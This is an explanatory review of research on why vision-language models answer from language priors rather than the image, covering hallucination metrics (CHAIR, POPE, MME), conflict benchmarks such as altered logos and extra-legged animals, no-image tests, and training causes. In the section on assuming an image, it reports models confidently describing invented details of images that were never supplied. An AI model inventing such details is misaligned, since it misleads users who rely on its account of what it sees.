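# Why vision-language models follow language priors over the image, and whether visual contrastive decoding corrects it

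## What does it mean for a model to answer from language and not from the image?

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and generate text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Sometimes the generated text follows what is usual in language and contradicts the image. For example, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of random noise to a photograph of a black banana among other fruit and tracked the probability that a model assigned to each color word. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable, while "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas in written text, became more probable.

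In this example, the model shifted toward "yellow" only as noise degraded the image. But the same error can occur with a sharp image. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models undegraded pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana, and on some of these pictures the models still favored the usual color. The causes may well differ between the two cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these models work.

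### From image to words

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of a typical model. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to place matching pictures and texts close together. A connector, sometimes just a single linear layer, then maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens alongside the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question. Detail can be lost before the language model processes anything. For example, LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that appears throughout this literature, takes in images at 336 by 336 pixels.

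The language model writes the reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words and the reply so far is "The banana is":

| Next word | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
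|---|---|---|---|
| black | 2 | 7.39 | 64% |
| yellow | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| green | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| brown | −1 | 0.37 | 3% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, and a word whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

A model can pick a word from such a distribution in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, here "black". Direct sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "black" in about 64 runs out of 100 and a wrong color in the other 36. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives a real example. Asked whether an image contains a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave a probability of 91.2% to "no", which was correct, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding gets this question right every time, while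 direct sampling gets it wrong about once in eleven tries. Some of the errors in published results are therefore unlucky draws, and Leng and colleagues used direct sampling as their baseline.

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake can spread. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) tested this on an older captioning model by comparing its normal captions with captions from a version that could not name absent objects. The words after the first invented object differed 47.3% of the time.

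### Four things that papers often merge

The word "hallucination" covers a good deal in this field, and four separate ideas tend to run together under it.

A **language prior** is the answer the model would give without the image. For the color of a banana, it is "yellow". A prior can be correct, as this one is for most photographs of bananas. It shows up clearly only on a conflict item, a test item where the image supports one answer and the prior another. Prior override occurs when the model gives the prior's answer even though the image contradicts it.

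**Co-occurrence bias** is the tendency to mention an object because it often appears in the training data with something else, usually an object that is in the picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked at images of dining tables from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. In four models, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the collection. This is a correlation, and common objects also appear often in correct captions, but co-occurrence bias would produce this pattern.

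**Object hallucination** means naming an object that is not in the image, whatever the cause, which could be a language prior, co-occurrence bias or poor visual perception. The yellow banana is not an example, since the banana is in the image and only its color is wrong. Liu and colleagues classify that as an attribute error and put errors about the relations between objects in a third category.

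In the last case, **failure to perceive**, the detail never enters the model's internal representation. This can happen because the resolution is low, or because CLIP's training rewards attention to the most prominent objects at the expense of backgrounds, counts and spatial relations. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) explains why it matters in practice to distinguish this failure from prior override, which looks the same from outside. A correction applied after the encoder can in principle undo an override, but it cannot restore information that the model never encoded.

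The simplest way to test whether a model is answering from language or from the image is to remove the image and ask again. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model answered "seven" both with and without the picture. They also compared the model's full probability distributions with and without the image on yes/no questions about objects, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.46 on questions the model got wrong and 1.20 on those it got right, so the image changed the model's output less when the answer was wrong. This is good evidence that the prior was strong, but weaker evidence about why the image didn't override it, because the model could also answer "seven" if its image encoder couldn't count to six.

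Swapping the image can show whether it affects the answer. If a blue banana replaces a yellow one and the answer changes to "blue", the image has some influence. Swaps can also separate co-occurrence bias from a language prior. If the model invented a fork because the scene contained a dining table, removing the table should remove the fork from the caption, while an answer that comes from the question's wording should stay. Another test changes the wording and keeps the image fixed. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes 500 pairs of texts that mention the same visual cues but set up different expectations. Weakening the expectation could change the final answer even where the model's answers to simple questions about the visual evidence stayed the same.

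Before today's vision-language models existed, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one predictor that was given only the image and another that was given only the preceding words, then checked which of them a captioning error resembled. In one example, a caption added a nonexistent fork to a plate of broccoli. The word-only predictor ranked "fork" first, while the image-only predictor listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The captioning models that hallucinated more made errors more like the word-only predictor's.

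To rule out a failure to perceive, researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given detail from those vectors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) applies this method to the encoders of six models. On the samples where answers were least sensitive to changes in the image, probes could usually distinguish an altered image from the original, yet the model's top answer rarely changed. In every model, the rate at which probes detected the alteration exceeded the rate at which the top answer changed by 0.66 to 0.71.

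A test by Ren and colleagues is less convincing. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and checked whether its CLIP encoder, used alone, matched the image to the name of the object. It was right 83% of the time, and they concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that the errors come mainly from the language side. But they also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. Together, the three figures imply that the object was present in the image for about 82% of these questions, so always answering "present" would have scored about 82% as well. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. Since the object was usually present, most of LLaVA-1.5's errors in this sample were missed objects rather than invented ones. For the invented ones, the test suggests, if anything, that the encoder is at fault.

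On the sharp recolored images, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that probes in the early layers of the language model could recover the color almost equally well whether the final answer followed the image or the prior. The blue banana that the model calls "yellow" is therefore a prior override. The noisy black banana is a more mixed case, because noise weakens the visual evidence itself. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) treat image clarity and prior strength as independent cues. They found that blurring an image makes a model rely on it less, whether the prior is weak or strong.

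### CHAIR, POPE and MME

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two measures of object hallucination, and neither identifies a cause.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, scores captions. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms to a standard name ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each one against the image's object labels and human-written captions. CHAIR-I is the number of mentions of absent objects divided by the number of all object mentions. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one absent object. Lower is better for both. Here are three invented captions, each for a different image:

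| Caption | Objects that CHAIR counts | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a chair with a laptop. | person, chair, laptop | none |
| A cat lies on a bed beside a book and a clock. | cat, bed, book, clock | book, clock |
| A dog chases a frisbee past a lighthouse. | dog, frisbee | none counted |

Two of the nine mentions are of absent objects, so CHAIR-I is 2/9, or 22%. One of the three captions contains an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 33%. Suppose the third image has no lighthouse. Neither score changes, because CHAIR counts only the 80 object categories of MSCOCO, and "lighthouse" is not among them. If it were, CHAIR-I would be 30% and CHAIR-S 67%.

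CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how much the model writes, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable. Li and colleagues asked models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", which mean nearly the same thing. mPLUG-Owl's average length rose from 36 to 99 words, and its CHAIR-S rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. A model can improve its score by saying less, since CHAIR does not penalize leaving things out. Recent work tends to ask for long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

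Li and colleagues designed POPE partly to avoid these problems. It asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", six per image, and for half of them the correct answer is yes. The other half ask about absent objects, which come from one of three sources:

- In the random split, they are any objects that the image does not contain.
- In the popular split, they are the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that this image lacks.
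- In the adversarial split, they are the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image.

For a photograph of two people at a dining table, a question from the random split might be about a zebra, one from the popular split about a car, and one from the adversarial split about a fork that isn't there. The adversarial questions directly target co-occurrence bias and are harder. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, was 88.7% accurate on the random split but 74.4% accurate on the adversarial one.

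The yes-rate is the share of questions that a model answers with yes, and on POPE it should be 50%. Some early models said yes far too often. The original LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and scored 50.8%, about chance. Later models often say yes too rarely, so anything that makes them say it more often can raise their accuracy without improving their use of the image. Yin and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude rule that answers yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random split, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy under greedy decoding from 87.1% to 89.6% and its yes-rate from 39.2% to 44.2%.

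Let *h* be the share of present objects to which the model says yes and *f* the share of absent objects to which it says yes. Because the two kinds of question are equally common, accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2 and the yes-rate is (*h* + *f*)/2, so *f* equals the yes-rate minus the accuracy plus one half. The crude rule raised *f* from 2.1% to 4.6%. The model said yes to more than twice as many absent objects, which is object hallucination in the strict sense, but its POPE accuracy still rose because it also missed fewer of the objects that were present. On the adversarial split, the same rule raised *f* from 9.0% to 16.5% and left accuracy unchanged at 83.6%.

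A gain in POPE accuracy means little without the yes-rate and the balance of present and absent objects in the questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a second test set to POPE, with one present and three absent objects per image. Pushing a model toward yes would hurt accuracy much more on this set.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark with 14 subtasks, including color and counting. It asks two questions about each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Its score adds ordinary accuracy to the share of images for which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that always says yes scores zero on the second measure.

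## How often do models follow expectation over the image?

Early visual question answering systems could score well with little use of the image, because the question alone often predicted the answer. In VQA, the first large dataset for the task, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Goyal and colleagues (2017) responded with VQA v2, which pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a guess from the question alone can be right for only one of the two. Meivar, Perek and colleagues recount in *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) that these pairs showed earlier models had exploited regularities in the answers.

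Agrawal and colleagues (2018) went further with VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which redistributes the questions so that the most frequent answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A system that has only learned to answer "tennis" to questions about sports will usually be wrong on the test set. The Stacked Attention Network, a standard system of the time, had about 52% accuracy on VQA v2 but about 25% on the VQA-CP version of the same data.

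Researchers can't reshuffle the training data of current models in this way because it covers much of the web, so they now change the test instead. Some alter or remove the image. Others ask for quantities that can't be determined from a single image, or add text that contradicts the image.

### Images that contradict expectation

A good conflict item needs a strong expectation and a picture that clearly breaks it. *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) introduced an early source of such pictures, a collection of 500 strange scenes called WHOOPS!, made with image generators. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) turned these scenes into a test called WHOOPS-AHA. For each scene, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a sentence that leads up to the strange detail and then stops. Each sentence comes with one set of endings that fits common sense and another that fits the picture. In an invented example, a picture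 of a cat in a birdcage might go with "The birdcage holds a", with "canary" and "cat" as the endings. This format makes it easy to compare the probabilities a model gives to the two kinds of ending.

ViLP, the benchmark introduced in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), has 300 questions, with 300 images that fit the usual answer and 600 that don't. A model that received no images still gave the correct answer for 92.33% of the items whose images fit, which confirms that the question text alone usually suggests the expected answer. On the 600 items whose images don't fit, people scored 98.33%, while the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70% and most commercial models scored below 60%.

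In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar things by one element and asked models to count. For the animals, they had one model list 100 well-known species and another draw each from the side and then add a leg. People checked the images and kept 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They generated the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code. The questions were neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?"), whereas some earlier benchmarks had put a misleading statement in the prompt. The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

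| Domain | Alteration | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | changed number of rings, stripes or other parts | 207 | 6.1% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | usual answer reversed in half of the images | 396 | 50.9% |
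| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. On altered pictures, their mean accuracy over the seven domains was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer.

That average combines domains that measure different things. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from neighboring cells in the image, not from a language prior. The other five domains are the real test of prior knowledge, and their average is 9.2%.

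Both prior override and poor counting seem to contribute to these errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, so that less of the picture hinted at the familiar subject, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. A probe on the image encoders' vectors also identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Together, these results are good evidence that expectation causes many of the errors. But even without the background, more than a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor the expected one, which looks like an inability to count. Smaller details also lowered accuracy, from 17.6% on shoe logos to 0.4% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. People also made mistakes on the test, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

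The perfect scores on unaltered pictures are weak evidence that the models counted, because a model that recognizes a puma can answer "four" without counting its legs. When Vo and colleagues asked questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models mostly said yes whether or not the picture had been altered, so they were right every time on unaltered subjects but only 25% of the time on altered ones. *CounterCount* (2026) uses pairs of normal and altered images for this reason. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most errors gave the usual count.

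The results for color are different. Visual CounterFact, the dataset behind *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), changes the color or size of everyday objects, and models often follow the image on it. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an experiment with the same design found that models reported the altered color on 64% to 79% of clear images. It also compared questions that name the object with questions that don't. In five of the six models, the influence of the usual color on clear images was only 6% to 12% of the answer for an unnamed object, so many of the remaining errors probably had another cause.

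Models sometimes follow the image even when the question asks for general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge while an altered image was in view, as if someone asked what color bananas usually are while holding up a blue one. Accuracy was 86% to 96% when the image agreed with general knowledge and 17.7% to 55.7% when it didn't, because the models reported what the picture showed. So there is no single rate at which models follow expectation. A plausible reason for the contrast with counting is that a color covers the whole object, while a fifth leg is one small part that a model has to find and tell apart from four others.

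#### Results from 2026

The models that Vo and colleagues tested are now old. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 128 questions from the same benchmark. GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 74.7%. None of these is its maker's strongest model. The sample is small and its mix of questions may differ, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 17%. Still, the 2025 models scored only 51% on their best domain, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

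The remaining errors can be hard to correct. One item shows an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, and Qwen3.8-27B answered "four" in all ten runs. In its written reasoning, it named the brand first and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4". Zhang and colleagues gave the model a finer view, with 84 visual tokens on the logo instead of 21, and it still answered "four" every time. They then edited its weights to instill a counting procedure that puts direct observation ahead of the typical value. With both changes, it answered "five" in six of seven runs and "six" in the other. The finer view alone didn't change the answer, but adding the counting procedure did, which makes this a very clear case of the prior overriding the image. Because it is a hand-picked hard case, it doesn't show how common such errors are.

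The best recent source for a rate is *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues point out that older benchmarks were built on the assumption that all models have the same priors. When they tested six models without images, pairs of models agreed less than 80% of the time, and models could answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, such as a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Each model first answers a four-option question without the image, which reveals its prior. Ma and colleagues discard the items where this blind answer is correct, then show the image and count how often the model repeats its blind answer.

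GPT-5.5 gave the blind answer on 26.0% of the items, Gemini 3 Flash on 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30.4%. Their accuracies on the same items were 69.9%, 68.0% and 65.9%. So between 87% and 90% of the three models' errors on these conflict items followed the prior, compared with about a third if the errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options. The figures don't show why the models err this way, since a model that can't make out the picture would fall back on the same answer.

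In Ma and colleagues' results, larger models mostly resist their priors better than smaller ones, although the paper concludes that they don't. The share of repeated answers falls from 63% for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 37% for the largest, and it falls by a similar amount from the smallest to the largest InternVL3.5 model. Some categories of question are exceptions. But on Vo and colleagues' counting tasks, larger Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. Size seems to help with some kinds of conflict and not with others.

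### No image at all

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions alone. The prompts still referred to an image. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On individual benchmarks, the figure ranged from 60% to 99%.

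These percentages overstate the problem, because the multiple-choice prompts told the models to select an answer and the ratio includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) right without images and 76.0% right with them, a ratio of 63%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 22.9 points without images and 51 with them, a ratio of 45%.

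A high score without the image proves that the questions are guessable, but not that the model ignores an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues showed how guessable questions can be by testing a small language model that cannot process images, so its score can only reflect the questions. They trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%.

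Asadi and colleagues also removed every question from three of the benchmarks that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. A model that always repeated the answer it gave without the image would score zero on these. With the images, the three models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they clearly used the pictures. They scored only 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options, which is roughly what guessing would give. The remaining questions are harder, and the models may have been unable to read microscope images. Still, the same model can evidently depend on the image in one benchmark and gain almost nothing from it in another.

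#### Assuming an image and being told to guess

Models without an image often write as if they had one. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no picture attached. Averaged over 20 subject areas, the models described invented details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models invented details without expressing doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

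OpenAI ran a similar test by removing the charts from questions about scientific charts. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that its earlier model o3 had still confidently answered 86.7% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-5. That low rate does not carry over to every kind of question and prompt, as Asadi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 show.

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images, using two prompts. One contained only the question. The other added that the image was missing and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reasons. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the question-only prompt gave the better result in 23 of 30 subjects, and the guessing prompt did in 5. They suggest that a model that assumes it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't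 use when told to guess. If so, the usual way of screening a benchmark, which is to ask a model to guess, misses some questions that can be answered without the image. However, the comparison covers only one model, and asking for reasons could also have affected accuracy.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for traces of this behavior inside two open models while an image was present. They labeled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. To keep the wording from revealing the label, they paired rephrasings of the same question that had led to different labels. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, simple probes on the models' internal vectors recovered the label with 72% to 75% accuracy, while a classifier given only the answer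 text reached 59% to 62%. The probes had a smaller advantage on the other two benchmarks.

Based on this difference, they propose that the question's text sometimes suggests the answer, and that at other times the model forms something like a false image and answers from that. For one of the two models, they measured how much the question changed the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a bare "What is the answer?". On MMMU-Pro the question raised it by 1.20, making the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD the question lowered it by 0.41. Yet many answers on VQA-RAD are also mirage-like, and nearly all of these are to questions that a person would need the image to answer.

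Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis, and their method could mislabel some answers. If a model answers "yellow" for a picture of a yellow banana, and would give the same answer without the picture, the method could count the answer as mirage-like even if the model had used the image.

### Sizes that a photograph cannot settle

A photograph alone can't show how tall a microwave is without a known distance or a reference object, since a small microwave nearby looks like a large one farther off. People combine what they see with knowledge of how big microwaves usually are. Meivar and colleagues chose the task of estimating object sizes from photographs because it reveals which kinds of evidence models use. They photographed 70 everyday scenes, measured objects in them with a tape measure, and wrote 331 questions. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true length.

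ChatGPT 5.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly without seeing the photographs. The best of 12 open models got 30.8% with the photographs, and one person who estimated from them got 39.3%. ChatGPT's lead over the best open model is about 20 questions. Because this comparison is between different models, it mostly shows that ChatGPT 5.5 knows more about the sizes of things. Seeing the photographs raised the scores of 11 of the 12 open models, including Qwen3.5-397B, which rose from 24.8% to 30.8%. On a larger set of more than 10,000 questions about nine kinds of object, however, the two largest Qwen models beat ChatGPT, which again had no images.

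To test how photographs helped models estimate an object's size, Meivar and colleagues grayed out everything except the object, then showed a different object from the same scene instead. Accuracy fell reliably in 8 of the 12 models, by as much as 20 points, so those models used the picture to work out what the object was. But when the researchers made the object 2.33 times as large in one version as in another, no model's estimates grew to match. Bending the whole scene with a lens effect reliably worsened only one model's estimates. The models seem to identify the object from the picture and then largely recall a typical size. They rely heavily on prior knowledge, though it is hard to call that a mistake on this task.

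The study also shows that a model can answer very differently when given a blank image than when given no image. On the 331 questions, Qwen3.5-397B scored 24.8% with no image but 4.8% with a plain gray one, and on the larger set the scores were 30.3% and 1.2%. This difference matters for any method that uses a blank or degraded image to estimate a language prior.

### Text that contradicts the image

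In the last type of test, the misleading expectation comes from the prompt. *Words or Vision* (2025) paired questions about images with text that agreed with the image, contradicted it or was irrelevant. When the text and the image disagreed, most models followed the text more than half the time, and open models did so more than commercial ones. Claude Sonnet was the most robust. Qwen2-VL-7B preferred the text less often overall, but it did so more often when the text was false (29% of cases) than when it was true (13%).

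Following a false answer in the user's prompt is a real weakness, but it differs from the language priors that the other tests measure. The model may follow the text because it treats what the user wrote as reliable, which can be reasonable when the picture is unclear. Such a test therefore shows how a model weighs the user's text against the image, and gives little evidence of what it would answer without either.

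Text can also strengthen a prior without stating a wrong answer. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name onto their altered pictures, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, counting accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points.

The measured rate at which a model follows text over images depends partly on how the tester laid out the prompt. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), models received a user's description that conflicted with an attached image or recording, and were told to answer from the attachment. Swapping the order of the description and the attachment changed the models' judgments. Earlier comparisons had sometimes moved the instruction together with the evidence, which mixes the effect of the instruction's position with the effect of the evidence's order.

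## Where do these language priors come from?

A prior like "bananas are yellow" must come from training, but several features of training could produce it, and others could make a model rely on it too much. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing the training or the model and measuring the effect. The evidence for others is only correlational, such as the finding that models hallucinate common objects more often than rare ones.

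### What training rewards

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on text alone. According to *When Language Overrules* (2025), the language model has typically been trained on trillions of tokens of text, and the encoder on a smaller dataset. The model therefore has expectations about bananas before it receives its first image.

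Later training on images and text only weakly penalizes these language priors. For each token in a training text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, whether or not it used the image to arrive at *p*. Suppose 95% of captions that mention a banana's color call it yellow and 5% call it green. A model that spread its guesses evenly over ten colors would have an average penalty of 2.30 (using natural logarithms). A model that ignored the image and always gave "yellow" 95% and "green" 5% would have an average penalty of 0.20. Using the image can remove only the remaining 0.20, so over 90% of the possible improvement requires no vision.

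Rohrbach and colleagues saw signs of this in one of their captioning models. Its errors were more like the word-only predictor's early in training and more like the image-only predictor's toward the end.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, studied instruction tuning, the stage at which a vision-language model learns from examples of good responses to instructions about images. They tracked the log-probability that LLaVA-1.5 assigned to the training responses during this stage, both with and without the image. It rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, and Chen and Li conclude that text drove the improvement.

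Their result supports a narrower conclusion. The difference between the gain with the image and the gain without it is the change in how much the image raises the log-probability of the right response. Equal gains mean that the model learned to write the expected kind of response while the image's contribution stayed about the same. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, gave a more worrying result. For the better responses, the gain was larger without the image than with it, so the image's contribution shrank.

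Chen and Li also intervened by adding a penalty for changes in the text-only probabilities. In instruction tuning, the penalty slightly improved scores on most general benchmarks (LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 35.7% to 37.2% on MMMU, for example). In preference tuning with a stronger penalty, the same model's hallucination rate on one benchmark fell by 27%, but this is relative to the model before preference tuning, so it includes any effect of preference tuning alone.

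Experiments on robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, show more directly how training can teach a model to ignore an input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that one policy followed the instruction in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. In scenes whose layout also identified the task, it followed a changed instruction in 0% of trials. In another experiment, every training frame contained a visual tag that identified the task, but the policy never learned to use it because the instruction was enough. A second family of policies still followed the changed instruction 28% of the time, so the effect depends on the training recipe. Still, training can evidently leave either input unused when the other is enough. In a caption, the preceding words are often enough to predict the next one, so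 the image is the input that may go unused.

### Training examples that don't need the image

Some instruction-tuning examples can be answered by guessing from the question alone. *VisNec* (2026) points out that the standard training objective gives these examples the same weight as the ones that require the image. Benchmarks with guessable questions could make the problem worse, because developers who choose between training recipes by benchmark score may favor recipes that produce models better at guessing. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement.

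A prompt can also reveal more than its designers intend. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), a model had to infer a task from example images with answers. Its average score was 76.0 when the prompt hinted at the task, but 44.2 with two examples and a generic prompt. It scored 100 when the same tasks were given as text. The model was relying on the hint, though these results don't show that its instruction data taught it to.

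Models may also copy false details from their training data. Li and colleagues noted that several early models learned from long responses written by text-only language models, which could include things that weren't in the image. InstructBLIP learned from public data with shorter text and invented far fewer objects, but its captions were also much shorter, which gave it far fewer chances to make a mistake. When asked for a short caption, it had a CHAIR-S of 3.7% and averaged 8.5 words, compared with 32.7% and 64.3 words for LLaVA.

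*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found almost no invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's training captions, yet the model invented many when it captioned the same images. This is a reason to doubt that copying from those captions explains much of the problem in this model.

### Objects that appear together

Models invent some objects more often than others. In the captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied, furniture made up 20% to 50% of the invented objects, depending on the model, and the most common invented object was nearly always a dining table. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before an invented dining table, and "laying" often came before an invented bed. Models also tended to invent laptops when captioning photographs of cats.

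Li and colleagues measured the pattern in four vision-language models. Between 42% and 55% of the objects the models invented were among the 10 most frequent of MSCOCO's 80 object categories, and 67% to 75% were among the 30 most frequent. In images with dining tables, 83% to 91% of the invented objects were among the 30 that most often appear with dining tables. These figures can't separate the effect of frequency from that of co-occurrence, because some objects, such as people and chairs, are common both overall and around tables.

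Like these figures, the resemblance between captioning errors and the word-only predictor's errors is only a correlation, with more than one possible explanation. Rohrbach and colleagues simplified one captioning model step by step. Removing its information about where things were in the image raised its CHAIR-S from 14.2% to 25.7% and made its errors more like the word-only predictor's. So a model can rely on language because it gets poor visual information, even if nothing has strengthened its prior.

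They came closer to a causal test by splitting the data so that pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. CHAIR-S rose from 8.4% to 11.3% in one model and from 15.4% to 21.3% in another. This increase would be expected if the models relied on familiar pairs, although unfamiliar combinations may also be harder to recognize. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) breaks up such pairs in the images themselves, using software that replaces parts of a picture.

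Li, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler edit, covering one object in each of 500 MSCOCO training images with a black rectangle and asking models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no only 49% of the time. The surroundings may have suggested the object, but the model may also have memorized the image or guessed what the rectangle was hiding. It did better on images it had not seen in training, which suggests memorization played some part.

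They then collected phrases with invented objects from the model's own captions and trained its output layer to make those phrases less probable. Correct "no" answers rose from 49% to 84%. The other published scores imply that correct "yes" answers fell from 95% to 82%, so part of the change was a general shift toward answering "no". Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 83%, and the share of captions with invented objects fell from 46.7% to 34.7%.

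This intervention is good evidence that learned habits of wording cause some object hallucination, but not that co-occurrence in the training data created those habits. Attempts to weaken particular associations test the role of co-occurrence more directly. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) gives examples in which retrained captioning models left out a surfboard, frisbee or kite that the original models had invented. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better performance after weakening learned links between objects and backgrounds.

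### Why models lean toward yes

On yes/no questions, a model may also have a default answer that has little to do with any particular object. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate with the share of questions whose correct answer is yes:

| Benchmark | Correct answer is yes | Model's yes-rate |
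|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% |
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% |
| POPE | 50% | 53.2% |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% |

The model's bias toward answering yes is strongest on tests that require close comparison, such as Winoground, where it must judge whether an image fits a caption when another caption has the same words in a different order. On MME, which includes many questions about landmarks, films and artworks, the same model answers no too often.

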